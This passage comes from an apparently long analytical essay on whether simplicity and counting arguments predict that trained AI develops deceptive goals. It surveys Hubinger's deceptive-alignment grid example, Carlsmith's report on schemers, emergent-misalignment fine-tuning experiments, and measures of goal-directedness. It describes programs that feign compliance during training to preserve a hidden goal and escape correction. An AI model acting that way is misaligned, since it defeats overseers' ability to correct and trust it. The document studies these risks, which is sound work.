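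They offer human evolution as an analogy, though not as proof. Natural selection favoured people who spread their genes, but people mostly care about things like food and pain. Early humans could not have learned about DNA from their senses, so a goal of spreading it would have required an inborn description of DNA. People sense food and pain directly, so goals about them can have much shorter descriptions.

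### Playing along

A program with an unintended goal can still score perfectly if it works out what training rewards and complies until training ends. Others call such programs schemers, while Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and give the example of a program that moves around a small grid for five rounds. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the program's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. Training can modify the program only after the first two rounds. If the program goes to B straight away, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three rounds. The strategy makes sense only if the program has a goal that extends beyond the current round, knows what training rewards, and expects training to end.

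Evan Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, turns this into a simplicity argument by splitting a program's complexity into three parts:

complexity of program ≈ world model + search procedure + goal

Hubinger assumes that any program that does well in a demanding environment needs about the same world model and search procedure, so any difference in simplicity comes from the goal. A program that directly shares the developers' objective has to contain a description of it, which gets longer as the objective gets more complicated. A deceptive program can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins forever, and can work out the developers' objective while running. The description of its goal stays the same length however complicated the developers' objective becomes, so beyond some point the deceptive program is the simplest. He is less worried about language models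 trained only to predict text, because that objective is already very simple.

The argument applies only when the result of training depends little on the path it takes. Hubinger has a separate argument for when the path matters more, in which simplicity is not the deciding factor. He concedes that deceptive programs need more computation, since they have to reason their way to complying. But he doubts that a preference for fast programs would prevent deception, because networks just large enough to fit their training data generalise worst, and developers will avoid them.

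### Simple in what sense?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, complains that these discussions are often vague about what "simple" means. He distinguishes three senses.

People sometimes call a hypothesis simple because it starts out probable. If everyone in a town of 1,000 is equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". In this sense of "simple", step 1 is true by definition, so we learn nothing about training from it. This usage also makes it easy to confuse a group with its members. Unintended goals might be more probable as a group because there are so many of them, even if none is simpler than the intended goal.

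Hubinger measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the network's algorithm, for instance in Python. This measure is close to Kolmogorov complexity and, like it, depends on the choice of language. Carlsmith isn't sure that this dependence is harmless here. It could well matter if the goals being compared differ by only a few dozen bits.

Carlsmith mostly uses a third measure, the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm. A network has a limited number of parameters, so one that uses fewer for its goal has more left for improving its score. He finds this the most convincing reason to believe step 1. There is also some evidence that randomly chosen parameters produce simple functions more often than complex ones, though he says he has not examined it in depth. He thought a theorem cited in support of this had almost no content, because one can always design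 a code that gives the likelier functions shorter descriptions.

### What a simpler goal would save

Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a simpler goal would save. If a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and it has at least 10,000 such concepts, then honesty takes up at most about a million parameters. Replacing honesty with a one-parameter goal would therefore save at most about a millionth of the network's capacity.

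Even this is too generous, because a deceptive program also needs the concept of honesty to pass for honest. Only the extra description length needed to make honesty the goal matters when the world model already represents it. This is K(goal | world model), not K(goal), and Carlsmith credits Hubinger and others with making the same point. If the goal only has to point to a concept, a label is enough. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a label takes at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the simplest possible goal would save about 50 parameters in a trillion.

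Robert Kirk had raised a similar objection in a comment on Hubinger's talk. A deceptive program must represent the training objective and refer to it when deciding how to comply. An honest program could use the same reference as its goal and be about as simple.

The objection depends on the network's parameters already containing the relevant concepts. A far more compressed program might contain little besides the laws of physics and compute everything else while running. It would have no stored concept of honesty to point to, and specifying where to find one would take a long description, as it did for Yudkowsky's Earth. But such a program would need an enormous amount of computation for each answer, so it is a poor model of any network that people could train.

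Whether 50 bits is a small saving depends on how training favours simplicity. If simplicity matters only because it frees parameters for other uses, 50 in a trillion are negligible. But if training selected programs with Solomonoff's probabilities, which halve with each extra bit, a 50-bit saving would make the simpler program about a quadrillion times as likely. Hubinger leans towards the second view in his talk. He measures the problem by the bits of pressure developers would need to add to overcome a preference for deception, and says he doesn't know whether the answer is nearer 10 or 10,000. Carlsmith declines to assume that training works this way, and neither he nor Hubinger has a measurement that would settle the question.

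Carlsmith suggests a way to test the stronger view. If training selects very strongly for simplicity and the path it takes doesn't matter, it should produce whatever long-term goal is simplest, even one that has nothing to do with the training. A network trained to collect gold coins might end up trying to maximise the amount of hydrogen in the universe. Carlsmith doubts this. One could reply that goals prominent in training are simpler for the network to adopt, but the intended goal is also prominent in training, so it would benefit too. Strong selection would also weaken the motive for deception, because a program that expected training to keep simplifying its goal, whatever it did, would gain little by pretending to have the intended one.

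He concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals than other programs, but that the difference may be very small. Schemers may also need extra parameters for the reasoning that deception requires, and Hubinger's three-part sum omits these parameters.

### Does a network have a place for its goal?

These estimates treat the goal as a separate component and assume that the rest of the program would pursue any other goal just as well. Shah's minimax program is built this way, but his lookup table isn't.

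Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, think trained networks are unlikely to have a separate "goal slot". A network with one would have to keep information and general methods that might be useful for some other goal, instead of specialising in the task at hand. They expect training to produce a collection of habits that different situations trigger. On this view, an AI's "goal" is only a convenient summary of its behaviour. "Collect gold coins forever" is short in English, but giving a network that goal might mean changing many habits.

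They add that a goal written explicitly into a system may not describe what the system does. They imagine hospital software that asks a language model for many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the number of plans is enormous, they expect the chosen plan to exploit the classifier's errors, for example by having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. The example is hypothetical but plausible. The software still has a goal, which is to minimise the classifier's score, but "avoid lawsuits" is a bad description of that score. An accurate description would have to include the classifier's mistakes, which could make it much longer than "avoid lawsuits".

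Belrose and Pope mainly argue against the related claim that training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. They point to a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples out of 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those examples gets most of the other problems wrong, yet networks trained this way generalise.

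*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* counts the wrong things, Hubinger replied in the discussion of the paper. His argument is about programs, and many programs can compute the same function. A machine that reads 1,000 random bits will run a particular 100-bit program on 2⁹⁰⁰ of the possible inputs, because the program ignores the other 900 bits. It will run a particular 600-bit program on only 2⁴⁰⁰. Far more inputs therefore produce a short program that draws a straight line than a long one that memorises every point, so a count of inputs correctly predicts that the machine will generalise.

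This answers the addition example, but it also turns the counting argument into a simplicity argument. Belrose and Pope's side replied that there is no reason to expect conclusions about such machines to carry over to neural networks. Hubinger said he had used the machines only to expose a mistake and that they were not his real reason for expecting deception. Belrose and Pope think the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that training is over.

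Other replies concerned the goal slot. One commenter agreed that the first highly useful AI systems may not have internal goals of the required kind, but pointed out that at least some people seem to have such goals. People scheme even though they have no tidy slot for goals either. Another commenter thought that training systems directly on tasks that require pursuing outcomes is enough reason to take the possibility seriously.

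Belrose later described the objection to goal slots as a fallback, needed only for readers who still accepted some form of the counting argument. The objection matters more for the simplicity argument, because without a separable goal, Hubinger's sum has no third term to compare, and a shorter goal no longer implies a shorter program.

### Is simplicity what matters?

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), Michael Timothy Bennett raises a different objection, to step 1. He accepts that simple models tend to generalise well but denies that simplicity is the cause. He attributes their success to what he calls weakness. A rule is weak if it excludes little beyond what the examples require it to exclude.

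Suppose a clerk is learning from examples which forms to accept. Every signed form so far has been in blue ink, so the rules "accept signed forms" and "accept forms signed in blue ink" agree on all the examples. "Accept signed forms" is the weaker rule because it permits more. It is also shorter in English, but it wouldn't be in a language with one word for "signed in blue ink" and no word for "signed". Rewording a rule can change its length without changing what it permits.

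Bennett proves that if a language has a term for every possible fact, every rule can be written as a single term, so length no longer distinguishes one rule from another. Real vocabularies are finite, and he argues that they tend to develop short expressions for weak rules because such vocabularies are more useful. On his account, short rules generalise well because they tend to be weak. In experiments that Bennett reports from earlier work, choosing weak rules over short ones improved the rate of generalisation by 110–500%.

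The proof that weakness is best assumes that all tasks are equally likely, the kind of assumption Belrose and Pope reject. And a correlation without causation can still support predictions, as long as the vocabulary stays the same. But if Bennett is right, the success of simple models gives no separate reason to expect simple goals. Carlsmith makes the related point that a preference for simplicity may help a network model the world because the world is fairly simple, but there is usually no "true goal" for a network's own goal to match.

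### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Experiments on language models offer evidence about what is simple for training to produce, though they weren't designed to test the whole argument. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took models that companies had already trained to behave well and trained them further on answers containing insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the models wrote insecure code but also began giving toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, so the security flaws alone can't explain it.

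Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. At least two rules fit their training examples: "write insecure code" and "behave badly". Both are short in English, and the models learned something closer to the second.

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues obtained the same effect with other narrow data, such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families and sizes, even when training can change the model only through a single "rank-1 adapter". This adapter leaves the original weights fixed and adds a second grid of numbers to one grid of them. The second grid is the product of a column of numbers and a row of numbers, so 10,000 numbers are enough to specify changes to all 25 million weights in a 5,000 by 5,000 grid. The change that makes the model misbehave broadly therefore has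 a very short description for someone who already has the original model.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) then compared this general solution with a narrow one, in which the model gives bad answers only on the subject it was trained on. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach, judging by its efficiency and stability. Efficiency is roughly how much a change of a given size improves the training score, and stability is how well the solution survives small disturbances.

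Zhang and colleagues looked for narrow solutions by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct repeatedly on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell over time. They wanted a run that fitted the financial data at least as well as another but behaved better on other subjects. The largest such improvement shrank as they sampled more answers, and they found none that was meaningful. In most of their experiments, broad misbehaviour increased as the model fitted the narrow data more closely.

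This supports step 1 if "simple" means "requiring little change to the network's parameters", but it gives much less support to the claim about goals. The models' answers can be explained without supposing that the models search for ways to achieve anything, and the misbehaviour is closely related to the training data, unlike a sudden interest in hydrogen. What counts as a small change also depends on the model's earlier training. Other work by Betley and colleagues, summarised in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), found that even harmless data such as outdated bird classifications can shift a model's apparent identity. A network that had never learned how different kinds of people write would presumably have no other identity to shift to.

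Zhang and colleagues found direct signs of this dependence. They could predict 20–50% of the variation in how harmless a model's answers would be after the narrow training, using only its internal responses to questions before that training. They also trained models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misbehaviour, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. Good chemistry answers don't fit the rule "behave badly", so part of the effect may come from models losing their earlier safety training.

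Other 2026 studies reproduced the effect but disagree about how robust it is. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models trained on medical, financial and sports data, using 168 prompts on other subjects and eight answers to each. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it highly sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but this depended largely on differences in the length of the answers. Once the experimenters removed those differences, they could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* calls the reason for the broad generalisation contested, and cites evidence that scores change substantially with the choice of judge or threshold.

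Some researchers also object that training on narrow data alone is unrealistic, and recommend mixing in ordinary, harmless examples. The rule "behave badly" would fit those examples poorly, while a rule limited to one subject could fit all the data. Training could then favour the broad rule only if its simplicity outweighed its worse fit.

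## What does knowing a program's purpose let us predict?

Suppose someone finds an unlabelled disk with a single program on it. Somebody almost certainly designed the program, but knowing that gives the finder almost no idea what it will do. The designer may have wanted a chess player, a payroll system or a screensaver, and may not have succeeded.

The philosopher Elliott Sober made the general point in *The Design Argument* (2004), an essay on whether living things are evidence of a creator. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. Comparing design with chance as explanations of the human eye therefore requires the probability that a designer would produce an eye with those features. Sober argues that we can't give this probability a value until we specify what the designer wanted and was able to do. We could assume that the designer wanted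 exactly this eye, which would make the probability 1, but that assumption would need its own evidence. Sober finds the same mistake in Stephen Jay Gould's argument against design, which claims that no sensible designer would have given the panda such a clumsy thumb. Sober's objection is separate from Dawkins's regress of designers, and it applies however simple or complex the designer is.

Some critics think this standard is too strict, because people often reasonably infer design from less evidence. A radio signal from space that listed the prime numbers would convince most people that somebody had sent it, even without independent evidence about the sender's aims. This may be a problem for Sober's account of how we recognise design, but it matters less for prediction. Anyone who has heard 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 can predict 13 from the pattern, and learning that the signal had a designer adds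 little.

Sober doesn't require us to know the designer's exact aims, either. Archaeologists often recognise an object as a tool without knowing what it was for, because they know a lot about people and their materials. Sometimes they can also work out its purpose. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek geared device that divers recovered from a shipwreck in 1901, had a gear with 223 teeth. If its maker had picked a number of teeth from 15 to 250 at random, the probability of exactly 223 would be 1 in 236. But ancient astronomers knew that eclipses recur in a cycle of 223 lunar months. Since 223 is prime, a maker who wanted to follow that cycle exactly needed a gear with 223 teeth or a multiple of 223. That purpose makes the gear almost certain. We would also expect a dial for eclipses, and researchers identified one on the back of the device.

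The person with the disk is in a similar position, because the maker was presumably a human programmer. If the file begins with the letters MZ, it is probably a program for DOS or Windows. If it is for Windows, the four bytes after the first sixty give the position of a second header, which identifies the type of processor. The finder can predict all this from programmers' conventions without knowing what the program is for. If the finder then sees the words "bishop" and "checkmate" in the file, the program probably plays chess, so it should accept castling and refuse to move a bishop along a row. The finder makes these predictions by combining the program's purpose with the rules of chess, which they already knew.

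### Goals, surroundings and limits

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, explained in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) why such predictions often work. He described an artefact as a meeting point between an inner environment (its materials and organisation) and an outer environment (its surroundings). If the inner environment suits the outer one, the artefact serves its purpose, and we can often predict its behaviour from that purpose and its surroundings alone.

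A bridge in normal use is simply a level surface for traffic. Someone crossing it would learn about the strength of its steel only if the bridge were overloaded. Simon thought that, in general, a well-adapted system's behaviour reflects its task in easy conditions, and in hard conditions also reveals the parts of its inner structure that limit performance.

Knowing that Python's plus sign is for adding numbers is enough to predict that 2 + 3 gives 5, but not that 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. The final 4 appears because the computer stores fractions in binary with a fixed number of digits, and neither 0.1 nor 0.2 has an exact binary form of that length. Similarly, knowing that the tiny chess program 4ku is meant to win at chess wouldn't let us predict its reported trouble with king and queen against a lone king.

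Simon's best-known example is an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but he attributes most of the irregularity to the beach, where the ant must go around pebbles and ripples. As with Campolo's maze, the goal is simple and the complexity comes from the surroundings. Predicting the path therefore requires a map of the beach as well as the ant's destination.

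Simon's account has two limits as a guide to prediction. First, we can't use it to work out in advance where a particular artefact stops being well adapted. We have to learn that from the artefact's mechanism, history or failures. Second, we can predict a specific action from a purpose only if few actions would serve that purpose. Simon argued that people and organisations usually "satisfice", meaning they look for something good enough, not the best. The more designs are good enough, the less we can tell from the purpose which one the maker chose.

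### Dennett's stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett classified predictions by the assumptions we make. From the physical stance, we predict what a system will do from its physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we predict that it will work as its maker intended. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven, even without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants.

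In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett applied all three stances to a chess computer. Predicting its moves from the physical stance is hopelessly slow, and for a good program even the design stance involves too much detail for a person to work through. The intentional stance requires only the position, the rules and the assumption that the computer is trying to win. Each step away from physics makes prediction easier but adds a way to be wrong. The design stance fails if the computer malfunctions, and the intentional stance also fails if the computer works perfectly but doesn't choose rationally.

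Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs show how the intentional stance and the design stance can lead to different predictions. When he reverses the winning rule, the intentional stance predicts that both programs will avoid three in a row. This is wrong for the program that uses a lookup table, because its maker filled in the table for the ordinary rule. Someone who takes the design stance and knows this predicts both programs correctly.

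In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett uses description length to judge whether a goal is a real feature of a system or just a convenient way of talking. He counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than writing the data out, even if the description has to allow for errors. He illustrates this with black and white bars printed with varying amounts of noise. Recording a picture of 900 dots one by one takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, the picture can instead be described by a short program for drawing bars and a list of the nine exceptions, which takes about 70 bits. With 10% wrong, the list takes about 420 bits. With 50% wrong, the list saves nothing, so there is no longer a pattern.

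Dennett then imagines a chess-playing computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, much like Wolfram's automata but in two dimensions. An observer could predict every cell exactly by applying the rule to the whole enormous grid, but one who recognises a chess player can look for a good move and predict the cells that would represent it. This takes far less work but is less reliable. Dennett holds that the computer's goal is as real as the bars, and that two observers may reasonably prefer different patterns, since one may tolerate more errors in return for a shorter description.

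### The result and the next move

Predicting a chess program's next move from the intentional stance requires finding a good move oneself, and a weak player can't do this for a strong program. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky considers a weak player who believes that Garry Kasparov is better than some other grandmaster. This belief changes the player's prediction of how the game will end. It doesn't change their guess about the next move, which depends only on their own understanding of the position.

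We can compare the two uncertainties in bits. Suppose a top chess engine is playing a novice, and an observer with modest knowledge gives the engine a 99.9% chance of winning. If we ignore the difference between a draw and a loss, the observer's uncertainty about the result is

0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) + 0.001 × log₂(1/0.001) ≈ 0.011 bits

Suppose also that the engine has 35 legal moves. The observer thinks three of them look good and gives each a 25% chance, then divides the remaining 25% equally among the other 32. The observer's uncertainty about the next move is 3.25 bits, nearly 300 times as much. If the observer is this uncertain about every move the engine makes in a 30-move game, the total is about 98 bits.

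| What the observer knows | Next move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The program names a square to move from and one to move to | 12 bits | |
| It plays legal chess | 5.1 bits | 1.6 bits |
| It plays to win, and does so far better than its opponent | 3.25 bits | 0.011 bits |

The 12 bits are the uncertainty if all 4,096 pairs of squares are equally likely. The middle row gives the uncertainty if all 35 legal moves are equally likely, and if a win, draw and loss are equally likely. On these assumptions, learning that the engine is strong and plays to win removes slightly more uncertainty about the next move (1.9 bits) than about the result (1.6 bits). The result becomes nearly certain because there was so little uncertainty about it to begin with.

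To predict the result of a game, we need to know both what each side is trying to do and how good it is at doing it. A novice facing a strong player is also trying to win, but will almost certainly lose. People usually learn how skilled the players are from earlier games.

We also can't learn much about a player's skill from how hard its individual moves are to predict. A player that picked its moves at random, using the observer's own probabilities, would have a next move exactly as hard to predict as the engine's seemed to be, at 3.25 bits. But it would choose one of the 32 unpromising moves a quarter of the time and would soon lose to any strong opponent. The engine's surprising moves, by contrast, tend to be better than the observer's guesses.

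Knowing a chess engine's goal sometimes lets us predict its move. If only one move avoids checkmate, even a weak player can find it by trying every legal move, and can be almost sure that the engine will play it.

### Measuring how well a goal summarises behaviour

Several researchers have tried to quantify Dennett's idea. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system from its behaviour. A device description specifies how the system reacts to each input, while an agent description specifies a goal and assumes that the system mostly does what best achieves that goal. The paper gives each kind of description a starting probability of 50%, then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of whichever kind predicted the behaviour better.

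Some of the examples come from Dennett. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor description of a falling stone because it doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because describing it as a device ("if it is too cold, start heating") is about as simple as describing it as an agent ("keep the temperature near the setting"). The network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plays well even without search. Describing it as an agent that wants to win is much simpler than describing it as a device, which takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

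In the experiments by Orseau and colleagues, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as a device, which reacts to the cell in front of it and its own last move, or as an agent, which tries to reach one of the balloons. There are about 10¹⁴ possible devices if they never make mistakes. The table gives the number of bits needed to encode the triangle's moves under each description, converted from the paper's natural logarithms. Each bit of difference doubles the odds in favour of the description that needs fewer bits.

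| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 bits | 54.1 bits |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26.2 bits | 16.3 bits |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 120.5 bits | 103.9 bits |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 93.0 bits | 43.7 bits |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204.3 bits | 207.9 bits |

The direct route makes an agent about 900 times as likely as a device, and the clumsy route about 100,000 times. Reaching a balloon that is hard to get to is stronger evidence of a goal, even if the triangle wastes many steps. In the fourth case, the agent description allows for changes of goal. Without that allowance, it takes 132.9 bits and the device description is better. For the random moves, treating all four directions as equally likely takes 200 bits, so neither description is useful, but the calculation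 still gives the device a probability of 92%.

The agent description has an advantage here because the program that plans the best route to each balloon isn't counted in its length. If devices can be any program, weighted as Solomonoff proposed, a device description can include the planner and the goal, so it needs to be longer than the agent description by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest making this difference matter more by using Schmidhuber's speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. This fits Dennett's view that goals are useful mainly to predictors with limited time.

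In an online discussion, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure of goal-directed intelligence that subtracts the complexity of the goal itself. To score a policy, we look for a goal and a set of initial beliefs under which it does well, then find the least complex policy that does at least as well by that goal and those beliefs. The score is the complexity of that least complex policy minus the combined complexity of the goal and the beliefs. Suppose the goal takes 300 bits to describe, the beliefs take 200, and every policy that does at least as well takes 1,000 or more. The score is then at least 500. If the goal is instead "do exactly what this policy does", describing it takes about as many bits as describing the policy, so the score is roughly zero.

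Kosoy's first version of complexity also counted running time and memory, because a short program that searches exhaustively might otherwise do as well as any policy. Kosoy later found that a version based on K alone also makes sense, provided that the initial beliefs rule out no possible environment. In that version, only policies that no computer can run get a perfect score. Kosoy left open how hard the score is to calculate, so for now it is more useful as a definition than as a test.

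MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a measure that researchers can calculate for small problems. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single choice among n actions, it is

MEG = max over β of E[log₂ π_β(a) − log₂(1/n)]

Here π_β is an imaginary chooser that takes each action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). It chooses at random when β = 0 and picks the best action more reliably as β grows. E is the average over the real system's actions a. The formula uses the level of competence, β, at which the goal best predicts those actions, and measures how many bits better that prediction is than a random guess.

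In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, on the left or right with equal probability. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting chooser does the same, and encoding the mouse's choice with its probabilities takes 0.72 bits on average. Encoding the choice with equal probabilities takes 1 bit, so MEG is the difference, 0.28. MEG is 1 for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese and 0 for one that ignores it. Because β can be negative, MEG is also 1 for a mouse that always runs away from the cheese. They accept this because a mouse that avoids cheese so consistently isn't doing so by accident.

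They also tested MEG on a windy 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one edge. As they made a policy more random, its score fell. When they enlarged the target area, the score of the best policy for reaching it also fell, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. But when they searched for the best-fitting goal instead, the score stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behavior better than the goal it was optimal for.

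A high score indicates that a goal summarises the behaviour observed so far, but the same goal may not summarise behaviour in new conditions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and add that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference leads them to different parts of the environment. Shah's table and his minimax program would get the same score on any of these measures of behaviour in ordinary games of tic-tac-toe.

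### Does the score belong to the system or the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score describes how well a particular model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are variations on the mouse. If there is no cheese, every path is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves optimally. If both paths lead into the same black hole, a mouse that "wants" to reach it can't be distinguished from one that doesn't care. MEG gives a score of zero when the system can't affect the outcome, but they point out that whether the system can affect the outcome depends on how the modeller describes outcomes. The modeller might count arriving from the left and from the right as different outcomes.

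Their more general objection is that behaviour doesn't show exactly what the goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It might want the cheese now, or want to claim it and eat it later. You can add to any goal a condition that has been true every time so far, and the behaviour will fit the goal with or without it. They also doubt that the methods will work outside toy problems. When two mice respond to each other, each mouse's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

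MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded part of this. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum MEG score if the goal can refer to the policy's own actions, so they think measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it produces would be uninformative. They recommend treating MEG as a measure of the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness.

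The objection is strong if we want to know what the mouse really wants, but weaker if we want to know how well a given goal predicts its behaviour. Once an observer has fixed the goal, the possible actions and the conditions, it is a matter of fact that "it goes for the cheese" saves 0.28 bits per choice. That figure depends on the observer's choices, but K also depends on a choice of language and is still useful. As for how detailed the goal should be, "this cheese" and "any cheese" give the same predictions until somebody offers the mouse another piece. A predictor needs to decide between them only if they expect that to happen, and then they can test the mouse first. In practice, though, people often want to use goals to predict behaviour in conditions they can't test beforehand.

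### One behaviour, many goals

Testing a system under more conditions doesn't always help identify its goal. If the system may be irrational, even a complete record of what it would do in every situation is compatible with any goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns reward functions into policies. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Observers see only the resulting policy, p(R) = π. For any R, some planner would produce π, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always output π. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose.

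One would expect to solve this by choosing the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. One combines the planner that always outputs π with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever π does. Given any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour, a short program can apply p to R to get π, then build an absurd pair from π. So

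K(absurd pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is small in any reasonable programming language. This holds for the correct pair too, so the correct pair can't be simpler than the absurd ones by more than a few bits.

The pair with the opposite goal is just as hard to rule out. If Shah's minimax program is changed to score a win −1 and a loss +1, and "highest" and "lowest" are swapped throughout, the new program is the same length as the original and makes exactly the same moves. One could describe it as having the goal of losing and always choosing the move that serves that goal worst.

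Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the pair most people would accept as correct is much more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify every human bias precisely, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and may change their minds. So the correct pair seems to contain much information that isn't in the policy.

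Daniel Kokotajlo disputed the conjecture in an online exchange with Armstrong. The absurd pairs contain a description of π, and Kokotajlo suggested that the shortest way to describe π might be to state the person's real planner and goal, then apply the planner to the goal. A search through programs in order of length would then find the correct pair before the absurd ones, which would need the same planner and goal plus some extra code. Kokotajlo claimed only that the paper hadn't ruled this out. He also argued that physicists find simplicity useful even though one could invent equally absurd divisions of physics into laws and starting conditions.

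Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict events, which corresponds to finding the policy. Splitting the policy into a planner and a goal is a further step, and the shortest program for a policy need not contain that split. He also thought that if there were a simple way to extract people's biases from their behaviour, somebody would probably have found it by now.

Kokotajlo is right that a complex pair might still be the simplest source of the behaviour, since a complicated policy has no short description of any kind. But his suggestion is a strong claim about people, because the shortest description of a human policy might instead describe how a brain develops, or the physics involved, without mentioning goals. Even if he is right, the correct pair is only a few bits shorter than the absurd ones, and the minimax example shows that the opposite goal may need no extra bits.

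Kosoy hopes to avoid the problem by requiring the goal to be much simpler than the policy π, which excludes the goal "do whatever π does". Kosoy conjectured that the goal of a sufficiently intelligent policy would be nearly unambiguous, but later suspected that the formal statement of this conjecture was false and needed revising.

None of this makes behaviour harder to predict, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, and every pair that fits it predicts the same actions. The predictions differ only when somebody changes one part of the pair and keeps the other. For example, an assistant that infers a person's goal in order to pursue it more competently than the person can is, in effect, keeping the goal, R, and replacing the person's way of pursuing it, p. If it has inferred the opposite goal, it will competently do the opposite of what the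 person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the assistant needs assumptions about what people value or how they reason, which it can't get from observing behaviour alone.

The two minimax programs are a small example of this. Engineers often write programs that minimise a number, usually called a cost. If a win has a cost of −1, such a program still plays to win. The label matters only if someone copies the scoring rule into another program that maximises its score, which would then play to lose. A note on the disk explaining that low scores are good would prevent that mistake, but watching the original program play would not, however many games it played.

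## How well does a history of selection or training predict behaviour?

Biologists have used the history of natural selection to predict what proportion of a wasp's offspring will be male. In most animals this proportion is about half, and R. A. Fisher explained why in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). Every animal has one mother and one father, so when males are scarce, the average son leaves more offspring than the average daughter, and selection favours mothers who produce more sons. This advantage disappears when there are as many males as females.

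Fisher's argument assumes that males compete for mates against males from the whole population. In *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (1967), the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out what sex ratio to expect when males compete mostly against their brothers, a situation he called local mate competition.

Suppose that n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one place. Their offspring mate there, and only the daughters leave to lay eggs elsewhere. If one mother makes a fraction x of her offspring male while the others all use a fraction r, her success per egg is

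W = (1 − x) + x · [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − r)] / [x + (n − 1)r]

The first term counts her daughters. The second counts the females that her sons mate with, which is her number of sons times the number of females per male. The fraction r is stable if no mother gains by departing from it, and a little calculus then gives

r = (n − 1) / 2n

With two mothers, r is a quarter. Suppose each lays 20 eggs. If both have 10 sons, each scores 20, from 10 daughters and 10 matings by her sons. If one mother switches to 5 sons, she has 15 daughters and her sons get a third of the matings with the 25 females, so her score rises to 23.3. Equal numbers of sons and daughters are therefore unstable. If both mothers have 5 sons, each scores 30, and neither can improve on that alone. Switching to 10 sons would lower her score to 26.7, and switching to 2 would lower it to 27.4. The formula approaches Fisher's half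 as the number of mothers grows. For a single mother it gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to mate with their sisters.

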